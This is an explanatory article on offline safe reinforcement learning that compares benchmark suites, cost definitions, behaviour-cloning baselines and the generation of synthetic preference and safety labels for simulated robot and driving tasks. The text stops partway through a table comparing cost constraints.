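# Offline safe reinforcement learning benchmarks and the generation of synthetic safety feedback

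## Background: learning safe behaviour from recorded data

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a car, from a fixed set of recordings. Reinforcement learning means learning from numerical rewards how to act over a series of steps, and "offline" means that the program cannot try anything out while it learns. The resulting controller has to do its task well and keep the total harm it causes during an episode under a limit. "Safe" refers only to this limit.

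Researchers mostly test their methods on simulated tasks, because a simulator can record the exact reward and harm at every step. Some now also use these figures to compute the judgments that a human supervisor would otherwise have to give, such as "this stretch of driving is better than that one" or "this stretch is unsafe". They then train a controller only on these computed judgments, which are called synthetic feedback.

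### A car, a goal and eight hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of simulated tasks. One of them, CarGoal1, is enough to explain the vocabulary. A small car must drive to a goal. When the car arrives, the goal moves to a new random place and the rest of the layout stays the same. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the task as having eight randomly placed hazard zones. An episode runs for 1,000 steps, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation.

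The car's state at each step consists of its own motion and distance readings towards the goal and the hazards. The car then takes an action, which here is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

Each step also produces two separate numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward is a constant times how much closer the car has moved to the goal since the last step, plus a bonus on arrival, as in the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*. It is negative when the car moves away from the goal. The cost is 1 for every step inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, as *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it. A trajectory is the record of all states, actions, rewards and costs in one episode.

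The reward does not discourage the car from driving through a hazard. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a standard algorithm that optimizes only reward, on CarGoal1, and it averaged a reward of 32.57 and a cost of 58.91 per episode, which means it spent about 59 of 1,000 steps inside a hazard. PPO-Lag, a variant with a penalty that rises while cost is above a set limit (25 in these runs), averaged a reward of 14.57 and a cost of 9.84. This is less than half of PPO's reward, but not all of that loss was necessary to stay within the limit, since RCPO, another constrained algorithm in the same comparison, had a reward of 18.49 and a cost of 21.45.

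The standard formal model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the 38-task DSRL suite on which much of the field runs its tests, write its objective as follows:

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here τ is a trajectory of T steps, R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, r₁ + … + r_T, and C(τ) is the sum of its costs, c₁ + … + c_T. The cost threshold κ is the highest total cost per episode that counts as safe. E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, which vary because the starting state is random, the same action can lead to different next states, and the policy may choose actions at random. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for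 Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same objective in nearly the same symbols, so the formulation is still in use.

Subtracting the cost from the reward and maximising the difference would require someone to choose how much reward a unit of cost is worth. On CarGoal1, PPO earns 18.00 more reward than PPO-Lag but incurs 49.07 more cost, so any weight below about 0.37 reward points per unit of cost ranks the less safe PPO policy higher. It is hard to decide in advance how many metres of progress would offset a step inside a hazard, and much easier to set a limit of 25 such steps.

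Some papers discount both future rewards and future costs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. The DSRL objective has no such factor, so every step counts equally.

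### Learning without trying things out

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as a case where this process cannot be used. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and nobody would let a partly trained one do so. Adding a constraint does not remove the problem, because a learner that explores will sometimes violate the constraint while learning where it lies.

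In offline learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset D that another policy (the behaviour policy, often unknown) has already collected. It must find the best policy it can from D, and that policy acts in the environment only after training is finished.

Learning from recorded data does not entirely remove the danger, because someone or something had to produce the dataset D. For DSRL, Liu and colleagues ran safe-learning algorithms in the simulator under many different thresholds and kept the trajectories, including violations. Records from careful human drivers or doctors, by contrast, would contain hardly any examples of what to avoid. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses that case, using datasets that contain no unsafe samples.

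Offline learning is hard because a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it, and the data do not show what would happen if it did. Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions of this kind counterfactual queries. The difference between the situations in the data and those the new policy encounters is called distribution shift.

They illustrate the damage with an older theorem. Suppose that every recorded state comes with the correct action, and that a policy trained to imitate those actions errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over an episode of H steps, the best available guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner could instead drive for itself and receive the correct action in the states it reached, the guarantee would improve to Hε. With H = 1,000, as in CarGoal1, and ε = 0.001, the bound is around one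 mistake per episode with driving practice and around 1,000 without it. The second bound guarantees nothing, since an episode has only 1,000 steps. The bound is quadratic because one mistake can take the car to a state that no recording covers, where its error rate is unknown and the next action may take it further from the recorded states. This is a worst case, and imitation often does far better in practice.

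Estimating costs adds another problem. Methods that go beyond imitation usually learn a critic, a function that estimates how much cost will follow if the car takes a given action in a given state. The data support these estimates for actions that resemble the recorded ones, but the estimates for other actions are guesses. An algorithm that looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick one whose cost was guessed too low. Suppose the car can take ten actions, each of which would really lead to a future cost of 30, and the estimates range from 20 to 40. The algorithm picks the action estimated at 20 and, with κ = 25, counts it as safe. Keswani and colleagues likewise note that minimising their hazard estimate over every possible action, recorded or not, makes the hazard look smaller than it is.

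In online learning, the car would drive into the hazard, incur the cost, and raise its estimate. Offline, no new experience corrects the estimate. Liu and colleagues note that small biases in a critic rarely matter much when reward is the only concern. They matter more when there is a cost threshold, because an estimate slightly too low can switch off the penalty, and one slightly too high can make the policy too cautious. CPQ, one of the critic-based algorithms in their comparison, showed both faults. On CarButton1, where the car must press buttons, its cost averaged 9.66 times the threshold. On the suite's road-driving tasks, its cost averaged 0.06 times the threshold, and it earned almost no reward.

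### Behaviour cloning, with and without the unsafe data

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, without using a critic. It makes the action taken in each recorded state as probable as possible. For continuous actions like steering, this often means minimising the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Training uses no reward or cost, so it isn't affected by errors in estimating cost.

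Researchers across the field use two versions of behaviour cloning (BC) as baselines. BC-All imitates the whole dataset, while BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories whose total cost is within the threshold κ. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues. Cost is the policy's average episode cost divided by κ, so 1 is the limit. Reward is scaled to run from roughly 0, for the lowest reward recorded for the task, to 1, for the highest.

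| Task | BC-All reward | BC-All cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| CarGoal2 (a harder layout) | 0.23 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity (a running robot with a speed limit) | 0.97 | 13.1 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| CarCircle2 (driving in circles between walls) | 0.76 | 6.44 | 0.54 | 3.38 |

On the running robot, discarding the unsafe trajectories before imitation lowers cost from thirteen times the limit to about half of it, for a small loss of reward. On CarGoal1, imitating all the trajectories already keeps cost at a third of the limit, so discarding the unsafe ones only lowers reward. A safe result on CarGoal1 is therefore weak evidence for a new method.

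BC-Safe is not always safe either. In the DSRL paper's complete results, it exceeds the limit on 7 of the 38 tasks, against 31 for BC-All, although the paper's commentary puts BC-Safe below the limit on every task. One likely reason is that errors compound over an episode. Liu and colleagues observe that many methods fail on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks but stay safe on nearly identical ones in BulletSafetyGym, a simulator with shorter episodes. BC-Safe fits this pattern, with a cost of 0.84 on the short CarCircle task and 1.38 and 3.38 on the two long ones. Luck may be another reason, since selecting trajectories by their outcome keeps reckless ones that happened to miss every hazard, and the clone learns from these as well as from the careful ones.

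BC-Safe uses only one bit of cost information per trajectory, indicating whether its cost is within the threshold. This makes it a useful baseline for any method that learns from labels. If an elaborate procedure with thousands of labels cannot outperform BC-Safe, the labels or the procedure have added little.

### From costs to labels

All of this assumes that somebody has written a cost function. That is easy in CarGoal1, where the simulator has the position of every hazard, but hard for a car in traffic or a robot working next to people. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) argues that in many real domains nobody can observe the rewards and costs, and that even experts find it difficult to design functions that reflect human values. People can, however, watch two clips and choose the better one, or watch a single clip and reject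 it as unsafe.

The clips are segments, runs of k consecutive steps cut from a trajectory. A preference label marks one of two segments as better. A safety label marks a single segment or a whole trajectory as safe (+1) or unsafe (−1). In the scheme of Gong and colleagues, the preference concerns only reward, so the preferred segment can be unsafe. For example, suppose the car cuts through a hazard and reaches the goal in one segment, while in another it goes round the hazard and is still on its way. The first segment gets the preference but may also get a safety label of −1. A preference label alone could not show that the segment is unsafe, because it marks one segment as better even when both are unsafe.

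To learn from comparisons, a program needs some assumption about how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each segment σ a score f(σ). The probability that a labeller prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is then

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / (exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)]))

which is a logistic function of the difference in score. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives more than 0.99. Only the difference matters, but its scale matters a good deal: multiply all scores by ten, and a labeller who was wavering at 0.73 becomes practically certain. The score may be the partial return, which is the sum of rewards within the segment, or it may rest on regret, meaning how far the decisions in the segment fall short of optimal ones. Gong and colleagues train with the regret version, and they list the Bradley-Terry assumption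 among the limitations of their method, since noisy human judgments may not follow it.

Human labels are slow to collect. Gong and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of segments for each of 38 simulated tasks. If each pair took twenty seconds to label, one person would need about 55 hours per task and roughly 2,100 hours in all, not counting safety labels. Their experiment with real human feedback covers two driving tasks. Labellers gave each kind of judgment in a separate run so that one judgment would not influence another. Because these tasks had no true reward or cost, people also had to judge the finished policies.

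Researchers therefore generate synthetic labels by taking a benchmark with recorded rewards and costs, computing the labels from those values, and hiding the values from the learning algorithm. They can change the threshold by rerunning a script. Because the simulator still has the true reward and cost, it can score the finished policy exactly.

### The order of work

An experimenter who takes this approach follows roughly these steps. The order matters because early choices limit what the experimenter can conclude from later results.

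1. Choose a suite and a task with reward and cost recorded at every step, and look at what behaviour the dataset contains.
2. Set κ, and decide what "unsafe" means for a whole episode and for a segment.
3. Fix the measures of reward and safety for the finished policy before training anything.
4. Cut the trajectories into segments, pair them, and compute preference labels from the recorded rewards.
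5. Compute safety labels from the recorded costs.
6. Hide the rewards and costs, and train on the states, actions and labels that remain.
7. Run the policy in the simulator, compare it with BC-All and BC-Safe, and check whether it would have done as well without informative labels.
8. Corrupt some of the labels on purpose to imitate human error, and collect real human labels for comparison where the budget allows.

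## Choosing a benchmark: what the suites and datasets cover

An experimenter needs recordings that include the cost of every step to compute safety labels, and a simulator to run the finished policy in. Before DSRL, the standard suites had either recordings or costs, but not both. OpenAI's Safety Gym, from 2019, had simulated navigation tasks with costs but no recordings. D4RL, from 2020, had recordings but no safety constraints, and *D5RL* (2024) describes it as perhaps the most widely used suite in offline reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues kept D4RL's interface for DSRL and added a record of costs. DSRL is still the usual choice in 2026. Keswani and colleagues test on it, for example, and several groups have made their own versions of its data.

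### Three simulators, 38 tasks

Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of the tasks. Sixteen are navigation tasks, in which one of two robots, Point or Car, must reach a goal, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles, each at two levels of difficulty. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot must move forward within a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym, which uses a different physics engine, supplies eight tasks with shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive supplies nine.

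The table groups the per-task figures of Liu and colleagues. An observation is the list of numbers that the policy receives at each step.

| Tasks | Agents | Steps per episode | Numbers per observation | Highest recorded episode cost | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (4) | Point, Car | 1,000 | 60–72 | 100–200 | 11,240 |
| Button (4) | Point, Car | 1,000 | 76–88 | 200–300 | 11,967 |
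| Push (4) | Point, Car | 1,000 | 76–88 | 150–250 | 12,899 |
| Circle (4) | Point, Car | 500 | 28–40 | 200–400 | 4,204 |
| Velocity (5) | Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer, Walker2d | 1,000 | 8–27 | 200–300 | 11,399 |
| Bullet Run (4) | Ball, Car, Drone, Ant | 100–200 | 7–33 | 40–150 | 5,397 |
| Bullet Circle (4) | Ball, Car, Drone, Ant | 200–500 | 8–34 | 80–200 | 9,987 |
| MetaDrive (9) | Road vehicle | 1,000 | 261 | 50–85 | 9,000 |

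The counts add up to 76,093. The paper's overview lists 886 fewer for Bullet-Safety-Gym, which is exactly the size of the BallCircle dataset, so its count probably leaves out that task.

The families define violations differently. Gong and colleagues describe the Goal, Button and Push tasks as requiring the robot to avoid hazards and obstacles. In the velocity tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it exceeds the speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward by circling fast, and in the Bullet version it incurs a cost for leaving the track or its surrounding safe region, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In MetaDrive, the vehicle incurs costs for colliding, leaving the road or speeding. Each task name combines road difficulty with traffic density, so "hardsparse" is a difficult road with few other cars.

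The DSRL datasets store any violation as one number per step. The package page lists seven arrays for each task: observations, next observations, actions, rewards, costs, and two kinds of marker for the end of an episode. None of them gives the type of violation, so an experimenter who computes labels for MetaDrive from the cost array can mark a stretch of driving as unsafe but can't tell from that array whether the car hit something or drove too fast. The arrays also don't identify the policy that produced each trajectory.

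The highest recorded costs also matter when choosing a task, because "unsafe" can mean occasional violations in one dataset and almost continuous violation in another. On CarGoal1 the maximum is 120, so even the worst recorded car spent only about an eighth of its 1,000 steps inside a hazard. On BallRun the cost reaches 80 in an episode of 100 steps. Every maximum in the list is a multiple of five, which suggests that Liu and colleagues capped the data at these values and so excluded the very worst behaviour.

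### How the trajectories came about

For the two robot simulators, Liu and colleagues trained policies online and recorded the policies' behaviour. Their library contains seven algorithms that maximise reward under a cost constraint, including PPO-Lag. On each task, they gradually raised or lowered the cost threshold during training, and they also varied the algorithm and its settings. Low thresholds push a policy towards caution and high ones permit recklessness, so varying the threshold produces a range of behaviour in between.

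A policy normally becomes less random during training as it settles on one way of acting. If this happens too early, the policy can no longer adapt when the threshold changes. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues kept the standard deviation of the actions at or above e⁻², or about 0.14. The car's actions range from −1 to 1, so even the best recorded driving contains some randomness.

They then merged all the trajectories and applied a density filter, which discards some of the trajectories whose total reward and total cost are close to those of many others. They also ran the filter during collection to avoid running out of memory. Suppose training yields 1,000 trajectories with a cost near 20 and ten with a cost near 100. If the filter keeps at most 50 from any one region, the share of high-cost trajectories rises from 1% to 17%.

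Thinning gives a learner more varied data, but it also makes the dataset's proportions a design decision. No single policy behaves like the mixture, and the share of unsafe trajectories is a poor guide to how often any policy was unsafe. BC-All imitates this mixture, so its constraint cost depends partly on how heavily the filter thinned each region. A new method that is safer than BC-All has therefore beaten a baseline that the dataset's makers could have made more or less safe by filtering differently.

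For the MetaDrive tasks, by contrast, Liu and colleagues drove the car with the Intelligent Driver Model, a traffic formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and its distance to the car ahead. They varied the formula's parameters to make the driving more or less aggressive. A learner on these tasks is therefore imitating a handwritten rule, which differs from imitating a trained policy and differs even more from imitating human drivers.

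### The cost-reward plot and lucky starts

Liu and colleagues show what behaviour a dataset contains by plotting each trajectory as a point, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. Widely scattered points mean varied behaviour. The upper edge of the points marks the highest reward recorded at each cost. If that edge rises to the right, a policy that accepts more cost can earn more reward.

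The edge rises clearly in the Bullet-Safety-Gym and velocity tasks and in most of MetaDrive, but not in Goal, Button or Push. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can quantify part of this contrast. The paper defines a trajectory as safe if its cost is below a threshold, and sets a high-reward mark for each task so that 10% of the safe trajectories exceed it. If reward were unrelated to cost, about 10% of the unsafe trajectories would exceed it too.

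| Task | Cost threshold | Share of trajectories that are safe | Share of unsafe trajectories with high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush2 | 40 | 38% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 40 | 54% | 13% |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 40 | 27% | 24% |
| BallRun | 40 | 34% | 73% |
| PointCircle1 | 40 | 19% | 87% |
| MetaDrive easymean | 40 | 63% | 89% |
| DroneCircle | 40 | 38% | 96% |

On DroneCircle, an unsafe trajectory is almost ten times as likely as a safe one to have a high reward, while on PointPush2 it is slightly less likely. HalfCheetahVelocity probably looks milder here than on the plot because these shares count every trajectory, whereas the plot's rising edge reflects only the best ones.

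DroneCircle is a better test of safety labels than PointPush2. On DroneCircle, 94% of the high-reward trajectories are unsafe, so preference labels that concern only reward will push a learner towards violations. If a method stays safe there, something other than those labels must be preventing violations. On PointPush2, a learner could ignore the safety labels and lose little, so an experiment that used only tasks like this one would be unlikely to show that the labels had any effect.

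The Goal, Button and Push tasks look so different because each episode starts from a random layout. Liu and colleagues point out that some starts, which they call "lucky", leave the robot a clear path to its goal, so it collects its reward without a violation. These episodes appear as dots in the top left corner of the plot, where reward is high and cost is low, however good or bad the policy is.

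Suppose a car always drives straight at the goal and ignores hazards. In one layout out of five its path is clear and the cost is 0, and in the other four the cost is 60. Its average cost is 48, nearly twice a threshold of 25, but 100 recorded episodes will include 20 with high reward and no cost. A second car that goes round the hazards might average a cost of 10 and a lower reward. Someone who picks the trajectories with low cost and the highest reward would choose the first car's 20 zero-cost episodes over all of the second car's episodes.

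The chosen episodes correctly show driving straight when the path is clear, but they contain no example of how to act with a hazard ahead. A policy that imitates them therefore has to extrapolate in the situations that matter for safety. Thinning may add to the problem, because the density filter favours trajectories with unusual combinations of cost and reward, and lucky trajectories have such combinations.

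Averaging a policy's results over many layouts would cancel out the luck of the layout. Liu and colleagues report that the trade-off between reward and cost reappears in their policies' training curves, where each point is an average over several episodes. The finished dataset can't be averaged this way because it doesn't record which trajectories came from the same policy, so a label computed from one trajectory's total cost depends on both the quality of the driving and the luck of the layout. The Bullet-Safety-Gym and velocity tasks are largely deterministic, so they mostly avoid this problem.

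### Three filters for altering the data

DSRL comes with three filters that change a dataset, and the same settings always give the same result. Experimenters can combine the filters, which by Liu and colleagues' count makes hundreds of datasets possible.

The density filter keeps only part of the data, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments most algorithms became safer with more trajectories. Two critic-based methods, CPQ and BCQ-Lag, were especially sensitive to the amount of data. CDT, a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, still performed well with little data. Studies of synthetic feedback should therefore use the same number of trajectories when comparing two kinds of label, because otherwise a difference in safety may only reflect the amount of data.

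The discarding filter removes the trajectories inside a chosen rectangle of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues used it to build two versions of each dataset. For the "tempting" version, they removed trajectories with costs in the lower half of the cost range and rewards in the upper half of the reward range. If costs run from 0 to 100 and rewards from 0 to 40, this deletes every trajectory with a cost below 50 and a reward above 20. The safe trajectories that remain have mediocre rewards, and all the high-reward ones are unsafe. For the "low-reward" version, they removed the unsafe trajectories with high rewards, which are those in the upper half of both ranges.

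Unsurprisingly, the tempting data usually led to high rewards and high costs on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and the low-reward data tended to make the algorithms safer. The tempting data also has a use that its makers don't mention. In a Goal or Push task, it removes the high-reward, low-cost trajectories in the top left corner of the plot, both the lucky ones and any that were safe and skilful. Removing the lucky ones creates the conflict between reward and cost that these tasks mostly lack. Without the skilful ones, a learner can do well only by combining pieces of different trajectories.

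The outlier filter falsifies the reward and cost of a chosen percentage of the high-cost trajectories. It changes their cost to below the threshold and their reward to a high value, but leaves their states and actions unchanged. In a trajectory with a lucky start, by contrast, the recorded reward and cost are true. Liu and colleagues tested 0, 1, 5 and 10% outliers. Several algorithms performed much worse with outliers, and on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks CPQ lost much of its reward and also incurred more cost.

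The percentage refers to the unsafe trajectories, so its effect depends on how many of those a dataset has. Seo and colleagues count 214 safe and 884 unsafe trajectories in PointCircle1. Falsifying 5% of the unsafe ones adds 44 trajectories to the safe group, which then make up 17% of it. In CarRun, they count 470 safe and 181 unsafe trajectories at its threshold of 20, so the same 5% adds only nine, or about 2% of the safe group. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over all the tasks of a simulator, so each average combines datasets with very different shares of falsified trajectories in the safe group. Fixing that share would be more informative, because BC-Safe imitates the supposedly safe trajectories.

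### What the data leave out

All of DSRL is simulated, and Liu and colleagues warn that researchers may fit their algorithms too closely to its three environments. The training data and the final test also come from the same simulator, with the same physics. Passing the test shows that a policy can handle new layouts, but not that it can handle a worn tyre or a faulty sensor.

The observations are short lists of numbers, from 7 for a ball on a track to 261 for a car in traffic, and none of the tasks uses camera images. This limits what a test of labels can show, because much of the difficulty of judging safety in practice is recognising the hazard. In CarGoal1, the policy gets the distance to each hazard directly from its sensors. Predicting safety labels from such readings is far easier than predicting them from video, where a model first has to detect the pedestrian.

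The cost is a single sum, as the MetaDrive tasks showed, and in many tasks it also ignores severity. In CarGoal1, a step at the edge of a hazard gets the same cost as a step through its centre. A human supervisor would probably judge the two steps differently, but labels computed from this cost can't reflect that difference.

The most serious limitation for synthetic feedback is that the algorithms that generated the robot data had access to the same cost function that the experimenter then uses to label it. Policies trained against a cost may keep a consistent margin around whatever incurs it, which could make safe segments easier to recognise than in recordings of people, who have never seen the function. *D5RL* raises a related objection to offline benchmarks in general. Realistic data can be far from optimal, so a learner has to join the good parts of several poor trajectories, but data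 from policies trained by reinforcement learning rarely require this.

The criticism still partly applies to MetaDrive. Its driving model does not learn from the cost, but varying the settings of one formula produces much more regular behaviour than a population of drivers would.

### New cuts of the same recordings

Several groups have rearranged DSRL's trajectories to resemble other situations, which changes the information the learner receives. These versions use the same simulators and experts as DSRL, so objections to either still apply.

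*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses violation-free datasets from 12 navigation and 5 velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. It also sets aside 100 unsafe samples per task to check cost functions written by a large language model. The learner therefore has very few known violations rather than none, which is perhaps more realistic.

*SafeMIL* (2025) builds a dataset for learning from bad examples. Among trajectories in the upper half of reward, it labels those in the lowest quarter of cost as preferred and those in the highest quarter as non-preferred. The learner gets 50 non-preferred trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones of both kinds. Across the six tasks, the preferred trajectories have a mean cost of 10 to 16 and the non-preferred ones a mean of 88 to 325. Because the selection drops the middle half of the cost range, the non-preferred mean is at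 least seven times the preferred mean on every task, and the dataset has none of the borderline cases that human labellers would find hard.

Seo and colleagues use all 38 tasks and give the learner two small sets of demonstrations: ten safe trajectories, which may be slow, and ten high-reward trajectories, which may be unsafe. The learner also gets the whole dataset without labels, and is never given rewards or costs. For experiments that required exact control over the mixture, they trained four new policies on each of six tasks. Two policies kept to the cost limit and two broke it. In each pair, one was near its best performance and the other was at about half of it. They could then vary the quality of the demonstrations in known steps, which DSRL's anonymous trajectories do not allow.

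The safety guarantee for their method assumes that every step in the safe demonstrations is free of violations. But they select these demonstrations by total cost, with a threshold of 40 on most tasks, so a "safe" trajectory can contain dozens of steps inside a hazard. The guarantee therefore does not apply to their version of the benchmark, although the method kept within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

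Seo and colleagues also used data from a real wheeled robot, which one operator steered past two obstacles with a joystick for 114 episodes. The operator deliberately drove ten episodes aggressively and ten conservatively, so the labels come from the driver's intention rather than a cost function. The policy trained on these recordings reached the goal in all ten trials without coming dangerously close to an obstacle. It took about 17 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for a policy that imitated only the conservative episodes. Ten trials in one small arena are very little evidence, but the training recordings are human data, which DSRL lacks.

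Studies also differ in which tasks they use. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses fifteen, made up of the five velocity tasks and ten from the Goal, Button and Circle families. It leaves out Push and both of the other simulators. Gong and colleagues generated their labels for all 38 tasks. Averages over different selections are not comparable, because the incentive to violate constraints varies so much from task to task. Comparisons of methods across papers should therefore use the results for individual tasks.

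### Newer suites

The new safety suites of 2026 are mostly for online learning. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor, with training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites. Some tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and others are new, such as one where a spider-like robot has to keep certain legs off the ground. Each task has three levels of difficulty.

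CRAX fills two of DSRL's gaps. It has a wider range of costs, including some that can grow as the robot goes deeper into a hazard or rises further above a height limit, and it offers camera images as observations, from the robot's own viewpoint or from outside. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe-learning algorithms, found that none was best everywhere, and describe learning safe policies from images as largely unsolved. To use CRAX for synthetic feedback, an experimenter would first have to train policies and record their trajectories, as Liu and colleagues did for DSRL. CRAX's speed makes this much more practical than it used to be, and the experimenter could also record which policy produced each trajectory.

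Tomilin and colleagues also list more specialised suites. HASARD sets safety tasks in a first-person shooter game, and SafeOR-Gym takes its problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how methods perform when conditions change after training. It disturbs the observations, actions, physics, rewards or timing, in 273 configurations. Methods designed for robustness did better than standard ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. The library covers offline learning and safe learning, but its robust safe methods learn online, so it does not yet test offline safe learning, the combination DSRL was made for.

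The choice of suite depends on the question.

| Question | Where to test it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety labels keep a learner away from rewarding violations? | DSRL's Circle tasks, BallRun and easy MetaDrive roads | Algorithms or a formula produced all the behaviour |
| Does a method cope with random layouts? | DSRL's Goal, Button and Push tasks | Lucky episodes, and a weak pull towards violations |
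| Do errors build up over longer episodes? | CarCircle in Bullet-Safety-Gym (300 steps) against CarCircle1 in Safety-Gymnasium (500 steps) | The physics and the length of a step differ too |
| Can a method learn safety with hardly any recorded violations? | DSRL with the unsafe data removed | The remaining trajectories still come from constrained training |
| Do labels work with camera images or graded costs? | CRAX | The experimenter has to record a dataset first |
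| Does a safe policy survive a change in conditions? | RobustRLlib's disturbances | Its robust safe methods learn online |
| Do preference labels alone teach a task? | D4RL | It has no costs, so it can't test safety |

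## Turning costs into a definition of safety

Using the costs in a dataset to judge whether a policy is safe requires deciding what incurs a cost, how to add the costs up, and how much is acceptable. MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, keeps these decisions in separate parts of its code. According to its *Cost Function* page, a cost function only turns the events of a step into a number, and a constraint built on top of it expresses the safety objective. Changing any of these decisions can reclassify a safe policy as unsafe, even though it drives exactly as before.

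### What earns a cost

CarGoal1 contains eight hazards and one vase. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the vase is not included in the cost calculation, so a car could hit it in every episode and still have a cost of 0. CarGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and its vases do count towards the cost.

*AutoCost* (2023), which aims for policies with no violations, describes hazards as dangerous but non-physical areas, unlike pillars, which the robot can hit. In the Run tasks of *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), the robot incurs a cost when it crosses either of two non-physical boundaries or exceeds a speed limit that depends on the robot. A cost of 1 in BallRun can therefore mean either that the ball crossed a boundary or that it exceeded the speed limit.

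MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page lists a default cost of 1 for leaving the road and for hitting a vehicle, a person or an object such as a traffic cone. But the code on the same page has no branch for hitting a person, so in that version a collision with a pedestrian apparently incurs no cost. The code also stops at the first event that applies, so leaving the road and hitting a car in the same step incurs a cost of 1, not 2. Speeding also incurs a cost in DSRL's driving tasks, but it is not on the page's list, and Liu and colleagues don't give the size of that cost.

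A cost does not have to measure danger. In several of the tasks in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), part of the cost measures how much energy the robot uses. Limiting that cost would make the robot use less energy, which most people would not call safety.

### What a sum hides

DSRL adds up the costs of all steps with equal weight, so the total does not distinguish severe violations from trivial ones. Suppose speeding has a cost of 1 per step, like MetaDrive's other violations. A car that hits another at full speed, with contact lasting a single step, has a total cost of 1, while a car that drives 1 km/h over the limit for 25 steps has a total cost of 25. With κ = 20, the crash counts as safe and the slight speeding does not. Likewise, in CarGoal1, a car that clips the edge of a hazard for 30 steps has a higher total cost than one that drives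 through the centre in 10.

MetaDrive's safety environment also lets the episode continue after a crash with a vehicle or object. According to its documentation, ending episodes too often would make training too hard. This is reasonable for training, but it means a car can crash, drive on to its destination and finish with a low cost.

The total also depends on the length of a simulation step. If a car takes 0.4 seconds to cross a hazard, the crossing adds 20 to the total with steps of 0.02 seconds and 10 with steps of 0.04 seconds. The same κ can therefore be strict in one simulator and lenient in another. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of costs differs between tasks even within Safety-Gymnasium.

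Discounting changes the meaning of κ again. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on every tenth step of a 1,000-step episode has a plain total of 100, five times a limit of 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total is about 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, half the limit. Papers that state their constraint with discounted costs but test the policy on plain totals, as Keswani and colleagues do, use κ for two quantities.

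A graded cost, as in some CRAX tasks, keeps some of the lost information. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the cost increases the further a robot exceeds its target speed. MetaDrive also reports at every step whether the car has hit a vehicle, hit an object or left the road. DSRL's recordings omit this information, but an experimenter can log it when running the trained policy and count crashes separately from other violations.

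### An average, a share of episodes, or no violations

Even with the costs and the total fixed, "under the limit" can mean several things. Three common versions are:

- Expected cost, as in the DSRL objective: E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.
- Probabilistic: P(C(τ) ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − δ. At least a given share of episodes must stay within κ. With δ = 0.1, that share is 90%.
- Zero violation: P(C(τ) = 0) = 1. No step of any episode may incur a cost.

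The expected-cost version lets a policy offset bad episodes with good ones. The table compares three invented policies, with κ = 20 and δ = 0.1.

| Policy | Average cost | Passes on average? | Episodes within 20 | Passes at 90%? | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 in half its episodes, 38 in the rest | 19 | Yes | 50% | No | 50% |
| B: 15 in every episode | 15 | Yes | 100% | Yes | 0% |
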